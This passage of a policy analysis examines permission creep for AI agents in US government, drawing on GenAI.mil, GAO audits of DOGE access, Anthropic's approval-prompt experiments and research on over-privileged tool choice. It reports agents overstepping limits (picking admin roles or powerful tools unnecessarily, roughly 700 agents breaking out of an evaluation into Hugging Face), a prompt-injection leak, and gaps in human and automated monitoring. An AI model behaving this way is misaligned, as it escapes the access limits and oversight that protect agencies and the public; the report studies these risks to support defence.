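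Most later counts are higher, but they are hard to compare. In May, Stanley testified that over 60,000 agents had been "deployed", fewer than the number built by April, perhaps because people build many agents they never use. In June, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) reported that more than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. By late September, the platform had seen more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, puts the total at more than half a million custom agents and says that Stanley had expected users to build only a handful.

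None of these figures is evidence of permission creep. Half a million agents that each tidy up an uploaded memo could do less damage than one agent that handles benefits. To find creep, an auditor would need to know what each agent can access and whether it still needs that access.

A little is publicly known about what the agents can reach, and their access seems to have changed during 2026. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the early limits in a DefenseScoop opinion piece, *Improved but incomplete*. His agent wrote a news brief every morning but couldn't email it to him. Agents could draw only on public sources and uploaded files, not on staff email or SharePoint, where offices keep shared documents. In June, CDAO announced that it was moving a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto GenAI.mil.

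An August briefing, *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), describes much wider access. It reports that users can connect their agents directly to the War Data Platform, which gathers logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data from across the department. An agent inherits its user's permissions, so it can't query a dataset that the user isn't allowed to see. The rules prohibit classified data, personally identifiable information and health information. Mike Olness, who manages a program in the department's standardization office, warns that an agent could quickly combine unclassified datasets into information that is itself classified.

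This briefing is weaker evidence than a technical specification. It describes some of its examples as a vision, and its last slide shows the prompt that Olness used to start drafting it with AI. It doesn't show how many agents use the connection or which datasets they query. None of these accounts describes agents that access other agencies' systems, so GenAI.mil has not yet tested the widest kind of access.

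If agents inherit permissions as Olness describes, a new agent can open only what its user can already open. But that includes any datasets the user should have lost access to. The user might never have opened them again, whereas an agent could search them all to answer one loosely worded question.

### How much of the benefit needs wide access

The two sides disagree partly about how much useful work agents can do without sensitive or cross-agency data. Supporters of restraint can point to GenAI.mil, where staff built their first 100,000 agents at about the time when, by Schaeffer's account, agents could use only public sources and uploaded files. Some of the most popular drafted lessons-learned reports or estimates of what an operation would require. There is clearly demand for agents with narrow access, although that doesn't show how much time they save. Schaeffer thought the limits kept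 the tool from being a true agent.

Fraud detection depends on comparing records from more than one agency, but the comparison doesn't require an agent with access to both sets. Suppose a benefits agency handles 1,000 claims a day and a caseworker needs ten minutes to check each claimant's wages by hand. The checks would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time employees. An ordinary program could look up the wages instead and return only whether they match what the claimant reported, so the agent would never read the wage records.

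Caseworkers would still have to look into the claims that didn't match. If 5% didn't match, this would take about eight hours a day, so letting the agent read wage records could save at most one more employee's time. If 60% didn't match, perhaps because employers often report late, the work would occupy more than 12 employees, and the case for wider access would be much stronger. An agency could measure this proportion in a few weeks, before giving an agent any access to the tax agency's data.

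Officials who want wide access have published few measurements of its benefits. Glassman said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains from AI, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. POGO found that in the first six months after the order on information silos, the administration had not shown that it had stopped any waste, fraud or abuse. Trials that gave similar teams the same work, with wide access for some agents and narrow access for others, would be more informative. If agents with narrow access saved nearly as much time, supporters of wide access would have to explain why the additional access was needed, but if they saved far less, supporters of restraint would have to acknowledge how much time their approach gives up.

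### Whether early limits last

The sides also disagree about what happens once an agent has proved useful. Phased deployment, which the Five Eyes agencies recommend, closely resembles permission creep. In both, an agent starts with little access, does well and receives more. Unlike permission creep, phased deployment includes an evaluation before each increase, which the agent can fail. An agency that is short of staff may find it hard to fail a popular agent.

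Good results on easy tasks are also poor evidence of how an agent will handle dangerous ones. An agent that has drafted 10,000 letters without a serious mistake has not shown how it would respond to a planted instruction if it could release payments. Supporters of wide access can reply that an agency learns how an agent handles real access only by giving it some, which is roughly Stanley's argument for fielding systems at 80%. That argument works well for faults that users notice and engineers can reverse, such as a badly formatted report, but a disclosed file or a stolen payment is much harder to undo.

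The GenAI.mil case suggests that early limits on agents' access can be short-lived. If Schaeffer's and Olness's accounts are both right, agents went from reading only uploaded files to reading department-wide data within about five months of the launch. Olness already describes the classified networks as the "next frontier". The expansion appears to have been deliberate and users may need the data, so it isn't permission creep. The rule that an agent can see no more than its user may also have held throughout. But an official who approved of Agent Designer in March because it could read only what people uploaded would no longer have had that reason by August.

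Supporters of restraint should soften their position if independent testers attacked widely connected agents under realistic conditions and rarely got them to misuse their access. That would meet much of the Five Eyes agencies' condition for relaxing their advice. It wouldn't satisfy POGO, because a perfectly secure agent can still use people's records in ways those people never expected. POGO would want to know who had access and for what purpose, and would want an enforced law.

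Supporters of wide access should soften their position if investigators trace serious losses to access that an agent's task did not require. Both sides would learn from tracking agents' permissions over time. An agency could choose a few hundred agents at random, list what each could access at launch, and repeat the check after six and twelve months, noting which permissions the work still needed and which had been removed. The published figures for GenAI.mil give the numbers of agents, sessions and users, but do not include such a record of permissions.

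## Whether human reviews and approvals keep access small

The view that existing rules suffice depends on people noticing excess access, both when they approve a request and when they later review the access they granted. Federal auditors have recently traced how agencies gave system access to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and the AI company Anthropic has measured how users respond when its coding agent asks permission to act. Each shows people doing part of this work, though neither directly tests access reviews for AI agents in government.

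DOGE's staff got their access differently from the benefits agent. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), the executive order that created DOGE in January 2025 directed agency heads to give its central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems, so wide access was the aim from the start. But agencies still handled the requests through tickets, approvals and account rules, much as they would for an agent.

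### Two employees at the Treasury

Most federal agencies make their payments through the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. GAO examined the access that two members of Treasury's DOGE team, "employee A" and "employee B", had to the bureau's payment systems between January 20 and April 11, 2025.

Employee B had an account and could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The bureau also let employee B read copies of the source code for two of those systems and a fourth one. It granted all of this within a week, from January 28 to February 3.

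For about a day, the account could also change data in the Secure Payment System, where agencies create and certify their payment files. The request ticket had switched between "read-only" and "read/write" several times, and its last entry before approval listed "read/write". Treasury officials said this confused the administrator, who granted write access on January 31. The bureau corrected the mistake on February 1. GAO found no evidence that any data was changed, and officials said employee B could not log in until February 5.

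This was a mistaken grant rather than permission creep. GAO blames it partly on the lack of a process for checking that the access administrators grant matches what officials approved. Such a check would have to compare the account's access with what the official intended. A program that compared it with the ticket's last entry might have found nothing wrong, because that entry also included a request for write access.

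GAO assessed the bureau against 14 controls based on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and found five fully in place. One did not apply because the team made no changes to the systems. The other eight, including all five controls on system access, were not fully in place. GAO made six recommendations in response.

| What went wrong | What GAO recommended | The bureau's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy did not say how much screening a person needs before getting broad access to payment data | Set a minimum | Took no clear position; said Treasury's manual already sets one |
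| Employee B never completed the required security training | Require training before broad access | Agreed |
| Employee B never signed the security rules, and officials assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had signed | Verify the signature before granting access | Took no clear position; said Treasury now has a process |
| The administrator granted write access by mistake | Check that access granted matches access approved | Agreed |
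| Nobody held an exit interview or got the exit papers signed | Create a process for sudden departures | Took no clear position; said its exit procedures don't apply to Treasury employees |
| Nobody noticed an unencrypted file of payment data going to another agency | Block such emails or review them | Agreed |

By September 2026 the bureau had implemented none of the six, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a later report on other agencies.

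Some human checks worked. The right managers and security officers approved employee B's requests, and the bureau removed the access on February 6, the day employee B resigned. An agency that removed access that promptly after every departure would have few leftover accounts.

### A file that no permission list would explain

Data can reach people whose permissions don't cover it, as happened with the unencrypted file. On January 30, employee B emailed it to two DOGE staff at another agency, the General Services Administration. The file listed names and payment amounts for more than 350 people. It was password-protected, but the email included the password. The bureau rated the disclosure as low risk because the file had no Social Security numbers or addresses. The bureau found the email only when it examined employee B's laptop after the resignation.

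According to GAO, employee A had asked a bureau employee for the file and then forwarded it to employee B. Employee A had no account on the payment systems, and employee B's access to their data began on January 31, the day after the email. On January 30, a reviewer with a perfect list of both people's permissions would have found that neither could open payment data, even though both had the file.

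Employee A also had "over the shoulder" access, which meant asking bureau staff to open any payment system and show particular data. This left no logs tied to employee A, so the bureau can't fully list the systems involved. A reviewer would have the same problem with an agent that gets records by asking another agent, unless the logs recorded who made the original request.

The Treasury case is weaker evidence about periodic reviews. Employee B stayed for 16 days, too short for a quarterly review to come due. None of the 14 controls covered such reviews, conflicting permissions, or combined access across systems. The audit therefore tested how carefully people granted access, but barely examined whether they would have reduced it later.

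### Unused access at the labor board

GAO's companion audit of the National Labor Relations Board, *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), reports that two DOGE staff asked for access to all seven of the board's human resources systems. On April 24, 2025, the board created accounts for them with access to two of the systems. The staff never collected their laptops, so the board did not complete the other five requests, and GAO found no sign-ins.

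That finding covers only April 16 to July 25, 2025, the term of the two staff members' agreements. An IT employee at the board had alleged that DOGE staff arrived in March and unlawfully accessed its case management systems. GAO left the earlier period to the board's inspector general, who was investigating, so GAO's report neither supports nor refutes the allegation.

According to the board's records, one employee's account in the payroll system could submit pay actions and also approve or reject them. Accountants would normally want different people to submit and approve. In the other system, the same account could create users, set other people's access and purge documents. The payroll system may have had a separate rule against approving one's own submissions, but the report doesn't mention one. GAO couldn't verify the permissions because the board had deleted the accounts before GAO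 checked them.

If the records are right, whoever approved this access could see both permissions in a risky pair. Unlike the benefits agent's two permissions, these were in one system and probably in one request. This supports having a list of forbidden pairs, because showing an approver both permissions may not be enough to stop the approval.

The board planned to open three more systems based on verbal requests, with no record of what level of access the staff wanted, so a later reviewer would have had nothing to compare those permissions with. The two granted permissions went unused for three months, and the board disabled the accounts shortly after the staff members' agreements expired. The expiry apparently prompted the removal, and many agents have no such end date.

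### Nobody has added up the total

GAO's September 2026 report covers six more agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total. Auditors could not determine whether team members could view personal data or change records. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer questions about access.

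The consumer bureau confirmed that DOGE staff had various levels of access to eight systems, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). It could show that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training. Education produced signed security rules for five of its six team members, as GAO notes in its summary, and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. These gaps look like Treasury's, but they are weaker evidence of carelessness because an agency that withholds a training record may still have done the training.

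Some agencies withheld records, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information, and the consumer bureau complained of "an undue burden on its operations". Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. GAO says its authority is clear. In August, GAO published new figures on DOGE's size but could not verify that every employee had completed the steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest (Newhouse (2026), in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*).

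None of these audits totals what one person could reach across agencies. "More than 23 systems" counts the systems whole teams could reach and doesn't show how many permissions anyone held. A total for each person could matter too. Government Executive (2026) matched the details of Treasury's employee B to public reporting on a man who later worked for DOGE at other agencies. An auditor would have to combine each agency's records to work out everything he had been able to see. GAO is preparing a second Treasury report on the department's other components, but that would still cover only one department.

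Fewer auditors may be available for such work. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and inspectors general are issuing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). If agencies can't or won't tell auditors what a six-person team could access, they will probably struggle to tell them what hundreds of agents can access.

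### Where the 93% approval rate comes from

Some agents ask a person to approve each risky action. According to a widely repeated figure, users of one coding agent approve 93% of its requests. This suggests that such approvals are no stricter than a quarterly review, even though the person sees each action before it happens.

The 93% figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default required user approval before running commands or changing files. The post gives no sample size, period or method for the figure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* is one of the works that repeat it, citing the post.

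In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a higher approval rate of 97%. Users may have become less careful since the earlier post, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests, but neither post includes enough detail about its data to tell.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Most requests from a coding agent are routine, such as running a test, and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, three very different reviewers could all approve 97% of them.

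| Reviewer | Requests that deserve refusal | Of those, refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a fairly reckless agent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Careful, with a safe agent, but sometimes changes their mind about the task | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random, with a reckless agent | 30 | 1 | 29 |

To tell these reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which requests deserved refusal. The simplest way is to plant some.

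### A test with planted commands

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. That is not much higher than the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code's users refuse. The comparison is loose, because the testers and users are different people and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. Still, people who had stopped reading the requests would refuse dangerous and ordinary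 ones at about the same rate.

The test probably exaggerates the problem for government. The testers had nothing at stake, and an official who approves access to payment records can spend an hour on the decision. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, replacing most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode. But these caveats can't easily account for an effect this large, and the decline over a session should worry any agency that plans to have caseworkers approve an agent's actions all day.

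The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't agree to everything. They may reject plans because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger. Even so, people reading a plan consider the whole job instead of the single command they see in a permission request. An agency could ask an official to approve an agent's task and its full list of permissions in one request instead of fifty.

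Approvers also can't assume that an agent has asked for the least access it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which an automated check blocked.

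### How prompts turn into standing permissions

People who tire of approving an agent's requests can turn off the prompts, and this produces permission creep. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, and others allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

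Anthropic puts the first kind at 5% and the second at 43%, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. About 48% of users had given the agent almost unlimited power to run commands if the figures cover all users, or about 24% if they cover only those who wrote rules. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether.

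Each rule probably made sense to the person who wrote it, since the agent had asked to run Python a dozen times that morning and done no harm. But the rule stays in force when the task changes. Requiring people to approve every small step can therefore leave an agent with more standing access than a moderately broad list of permissions would have given it at the start.

Auto mode avoids some of this by having software judge the riskier actions. It also sets aside the broadest rules while running. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and missed six that the testers caught. Anthropic also compared sessions from actual use that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the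 harm, so this comparison is less reliable than the test with planted commands.

The software can also misjudge consent. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. An official can make the same error by treating an old approval as consent to a new use. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, although its own test suggests that they should not do so through a stream of prompts.

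Replacing the human reviewer with software doesn't solve the problem of tracking an agent's total access either. The software receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but no list of the accounts the agent holds elsewhere. It would have no basis for blocking a routine payment that the benefits agent released to bank details it had changed the week before.

### Skipped checks or checks that miss the total

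Human review can miss excess access for two reasons. Reviewers may skip the check or do it carelessly, in which case agencies need more discipline, more staff or fewer requests. Reviewers may also check properly but miss the danger because they see only part of the agent's access. More discipline would not fix that problem, so agencies would have to change what reviewers see.

The evidence that reviewers skip checks or do them inattentively is stronger. Treasury officials gave employee B access to payment systems without the required training or signature, and nobody compared the access granted with the access approved. Anthropic's testers approved six out of seven dangerous commands shown on their screens. In both cases, the reviewers could have made the right decision without information from another system.

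The support for the other explanation is mostly argument, plus one real case, the forwarded file at Treasury, in which correct lists of permissions would have misled a careful reviewer. There is less evidence for this explanation partly because auditors have hardly looked for such cases. GAO checked each agency separately and, at Treasury, used a list of controls that did not include total access, so it could easily find skipped steps but could find dangerous levels of total access only by luck.

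Figures on excess permissions don't show whether human reviews keep access small. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically, for example to test code) had more permissions than they needed. That rate shows that excess is normal for software, but not whether anybody had reviewed those permissions or what a reviewer would have done. The GAO reports give no rates for late account removal or missed access reviews. An agency would need those rates to know how much it could gain from removing accounts and reviewing access on time.

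An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would plant two kinds of problems in a set of agent accounts and ask real system owners to review the accounts. One is a permission in a single system that the agent no longer needs. The other is a pair of permissions in two systems, like the benefits agent's, that the agent still needs but that are dangerous together. Some reviewers would see one system at a time, as most do now, and others would see all of each agent's permissions.

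| Planted problem | Expected result if reviewers are inattentive | Expected result if they are careful but see too little |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover permission in one system | Most miss it | Most catch it |
| Dangerous pair, shown one system at a time | Most miss it | Most miss it |
| Dangerous pair, shown on one combined list | Most miss it | Most catch it |

With about 100 reviewers in each group, the experiment would usually detect a difference as large as 30% versus 50% of problems caught. It should include many harmless permissions, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't look careful. Some reviewers should also receive a list of forbidden pairs of permissions, since the labor board's records suggest that people may approve a risky pair even when they can see both permissions.

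*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a study of how people approve permission requests during a task. The study would compare prompts shown one at a time with batches of requests that include an explanation, and would measure how often people approve malicious requests and how long they take. The system that issues permissions would provide the explanation, rather than the agent, because planted instructions could control the agent.

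People may take more care in an experiment than at work, so auditors would also need to examine real accounts. They could draw a random sample of agents, list everything each one can reach, and mark the leftover permissions and dangerous pairs of permissions. For each problem, they would then check whether the last scheduled review took place. If most of the problems had gone without a review, agencies should start by enforcing the rules they have. If most had passed a review completed on time, stricter enforcement would change little.

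## What insider cases show, and how far agents resemble insiders

Auditors rarely add up everything an account can reach while its use seems normal. Investigators try to do so after a betrayal, because they need to know how much harm one person could have done. Four US cases show what they found: Robert Hanssen at the FBI, Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency (NSA), Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard, and the Akhter brothers at a federal contractor. In each of these insider cases, someone misused access an organization had given them.

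### Robert Hanssen's ordinary permissions

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, with long breaks, over a 22-year period. After his arrest in February 2001, the attorney general asked William Webster, a former FBI director, to lead the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs. The commission's report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), estimates that Hanssen handed over about 6,000 pages of classified documents and 26 computer diskettes.

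In his last period of spying, Hanssen took most of his material from the Automated Case Support system, the FBI's main investigative database, using only his ordinary permissions. Nearly everyone at the FBI had an account. Employees could restrict a case file to the people working on it or to one field office, but many didn't know this. The FBI later decided that about 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions. Much of the rest was open to the whole bureau.

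Two parts of the case do look like permission creep. When the FBI posted Hanssen to the State Department as a liaison officer, he kept full access to the case system. His job included carrying classified information between the two departments, so he probably needed some of that access, but it is hard to see why he needed all of it. He also returned to units he had left and logged on to their separate systems. In 1993 he went back to his old section and produced summaries of current double-agent cases.

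The FBI could have seen what Hanssen was doing, because its computers recorded his activity. After his arrest, staff used the logs to identify thousands of files he had opened. Hardly anyone read the logs before then, although Hanssen had searched the system for his own name and home address. He told the commission that if the FBI had been monitoring computer use, "it would have affected the way I used the machine".

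*Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security* reports that the FBI responded by strengthening its computer audits and making its security program a stand-alone organization. It also confirms that Hanssen did not need to hack the case system, because his legitimate permissions were enough.

But the FBI also widened access to the same system. Restrictions on case files had slowed the investigation of the September 2001 attacks, so in October senior officials removed the automatic restrictions from 19 kinds of case in a single evening. Employees had less than a day to ask for exceptions. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs found that the officials had essentially not consulted the bureau's security staff. The officials had a good operational reason, but the change let people across the FBI read information from foreign intelligence warrants, whose use in criminal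 cases is tightly restricted. The commission thought nobody had foreseen this result.

Some FBI offices distrusted the case system even before Hanssen's arrest and kept sensitive files out of it. Counterespionage units reported that colleagues had built separate databases, which the bureau's security staff did not supervise. This caution protected some sources from Hanssen, but it also meant that nobody could have worked out an employee's total access from the official systems alone. An agency could have the same trouble working out an AI agent's total access if teams that distrust a shared system start keeping their own copies of its data.

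### Wide access from the first day

Jack Teixeira, who posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord, had access to a top-secret Pentagon network because he maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). The Air Force inspector general found that people had confused access to a classified system with a "need to know", which is a valid reason to read particular information on it. Teixeira needed access to the network to maintain it, but that didn't give him a reason to read the intelligence it carried.

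The warning signs in this case concerned his conduct rather than his permissions. Members of his unit knew of as many as four incidents of questionable activity, and a smaller number knew more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. They did not report their concerns above the squadron. An access review might not have helped, because his access matched his job as a computer technician.

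MeriTalk reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, including the wing's commander, who was relieved of command. Discipline may make supervisors more alert, but it doesn't stop the people who maintain a system from being able to read what is on it. An agent that maintains government databases would raise the same problem.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who began disclosing classified documents in 2013, had also worked as a systems administrator. Administrators usually need broad access from the start, so his case too is better evidence about powerful jobs than about permissions that accumulate over time. The NSA ran the networks, so it was in the best position to see how far his access extended.

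More than three years after Snowden's disclosures began, the House Intelligence Committee still thought the NSA and the other intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent another massive leak, according to highlights of its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee was hostile to Snowden, and a critic writing for The Century Foundation called its published summary one-sided and "contemptuous of fact". The committee's complaint about the NSA is easier to believe than its portrait of Snowden, because the complaint did nothing to strengthen the case against him.

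### Access that outlasted the job

The brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that supplied software and services to more than 45 federal agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Each agency could presumably see what the contractor's staff did in its own systems, but only the contractor could easily have listed everything the brothers could access.

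They misused this access while they still worked there. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database, and somebody then used it to get into that person's email. Sohaib may have needed to query the database for his work, but he had no legitimate reason to look up that password.

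The contractor fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. The U.S. Department of Justice says they immediately began trying to damage the company and its government customers, including by deleting databases. They evidently still had access for at least a few minutes after being fired. A quarterly review could not have helped, but the contractor could have closed their accounts before the meeting.

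Vetting had failed too. Both brothers had been to prison for an earlier scheme that included conspiring to get into State Department computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud* gives their sentences as 39 months for Muneeb and 24 for Sohaib.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and a federal jury convicted Sohaib. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026. The convictions don't show whether the contractor or its customers now remove access sooner.

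### Little evidence of gradual build-up

| Case | Access | How the person got it | Who could have seen the total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | FBI case files and his old units' systems | Ordinary staff permissions, some kept after he changed jobs | The FBI, from its logs | Broad access for everyone, and unread logs |
| Snowden | NSA networks | Technical work as a contractor | The NSA | Broad access from the start |
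| Teixeira | A top-secret network | Computer maintenance job | The Air Force, though his unit saw only parts of his conduct | Broad access from the start, and weak supervision |
| Akhter brothers | Databases of a contractor's federal customers | Contractor jobs | Their employer | Poor vetting and late removal |

None of the four cases is a clear example of permission creep. Hanssen's is the closest, but he could have done most of the damage he did in his last period of spying with the permissions of any headquarters supervisor. If the FBI had removed every leftover permission and changed nothing else, he would still have had access to the case system.

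The commission also describes Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union. His case is closer to permission creep in one respect, because the CIA once expanded his computer access even though managers had expressed concern about his trustworthiness. When Ames logged in, he was surprised to find information about double agents that he had no established need to see. This later grant of access added to the harm, but it was a single careless grant rather than a long series of sensible ones.

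These cases therefore offer more support for limiting access at the start, reading logs and closing accounts promptly than for any theory about gradual growth of access. They are also a biased sample, because investigators study people who have done serious harm rather than employees who accumulate unneeded permissions and never misuse them.

### How agents differ from insiders

An agent that misuses its access would look much like Hanssen in the logs. It has a valid account, it opens the systems it uses every day, and each action is within its permissions. Security tools designed to detect outsiders breaking in would be unlikely to flag it. The FBI's experience suggests that the misuse might be caught if someone compared the account's activity with the work the agent is supposed to do.

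**Motive.** Hanssen wanted money, and received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. Agents that overstep mostly seem to be trying to finish the job. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, Anthropic reports that the overreach it found occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model) and was aimed at completing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. Even at that rate, an agency whose agents produced a million completions a day could have dozens of cases daily. Screening for debts or foreign contacts might expose a spy, but it is useless against a system that oversteps because it is trying to be helpful.

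A foreign service has to find an employee willing to betray their country, and approaching one is risky. Prompt injection may let an attacker redirect an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, without having to recruit anyone disloyal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a reported case in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. An access token limited to the repository the agent was working on would have prevented the leak.

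A leftover permission therefore matters more when an agent holds it than when a loyal employee does. An agency can reasonably hope that the employee won't use access they don't need, but with an agent it also has to consider everyone who can put text in front of the agent. For a benefits agent, that includes every claimant who uploads a document.

An agent could take records much faster than Hanssen, who took 6,000 pages over 22 years, or about 270 a year. It could read that many in minutes, so a monthly review of its logs might establish what it took but would come too late to stop it. The Akhters' case shows that people can also act quickly, at least when destroying records rather than collecting them.

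A single misleading document may fool all 100 agents that an agency creates from one model, whereas 100 employees would differ in character and most would be honest. Agents can also act together. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents joined in after exchanging messages, although the evaluation was meant to keep them isolated. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents obtained access that nobody had granted, so this was escalation rather than permission creep, but it shows that reviewing agents one at a time can miss what a group of them will do.

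**Vetting and careers.** The commission recommended financial disclosure for FBI staff and lie-detector tests for those with the most sensitive access. An agent has no finances or past employers to check, and no job or pension to lose. Hanssen said that monitoring would have changed his behavior, but an agent doesn't fear an audit, so reading its logs helps catch misuse but does much less to deter it.

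Agencies do have one advantage with agents over human insiders, because they can test an agent thousands of times before giving it any access. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran 13,600 trials on five commercially hosted models for about $118. No background check on a person is as cheap or as easy to repeat. But the results apply only to the version tested. If the agency later replaces the model behind an account, it is in effect giving a new employee all of the previous one's access.

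### What agents do with spare access

People don't use most of their excess permissions. If agents didn't either, permission creep would matter mainly when an attacker took control of them. Researchers have tested whether agents show the same restraint by giving them more power than they need and watching which tools they choose.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran the test mentioned earlier, of 11 models across 544 scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six simulated tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The first attempt with each ordinary tool produced a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second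 attempt would have worked.

The main measure was how often a model chose a more powerful tool while it still had ordinary tools to try. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Yang and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that models are more cautious in regulated fields such as government. The six models that exceeded 30% overall also exceeded 30% on the government tasks, and one of them, DeepSeek-v3.2, had a slightly higher rate on those tasks (34.9%) than overall (31.8%).

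Errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool as its first step in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. This is worrying for government, where an agent may have to work with old systems that often time out. An agent might leave an unneeded permission unused for months, then use it when the normal route is down.

In October, Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test on eight models. They found that the original measure misses part of the problem because it stops counting after an agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second try would have succeeded. The table gives their results for the five hosted models without special instructions.

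| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task | Completed it with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% | 11.9% |

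Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained in the first column, but it used a powerful tool in seven out of eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it finished only a fifth of the tasks. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often saying that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This is good for security but might frustrate the team waiting for the work. A team that compared these models only by tasks finished would choose Qwen3.5, which freely uses any spare access it has.

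When Parkinson and colleagues labeled each tool with its level of power and told the model to prefer the least powerful one, Qwen3.5 completed 51.1% of tasks with ordinary tools alone, up from 18.8%. It still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Labels without the instruction mostly led the models to try ordinary tools first and then use powerful ones anyway.

Llama-3.1-8B chose a powerful tool too early in 55.9% of scenarios in the first study but 12.9% in the second, perhaps because the researchers ran it differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the two studies. The scenarios always offered three unnecessary powerful tools and made the ordinary ones fail, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents overreach at work. They do show that many models can't be relied on to avoid using access they don't need, so removing unneeded tools is more reliable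 than asking a model not to use them.

### When agents go beyond what they were given

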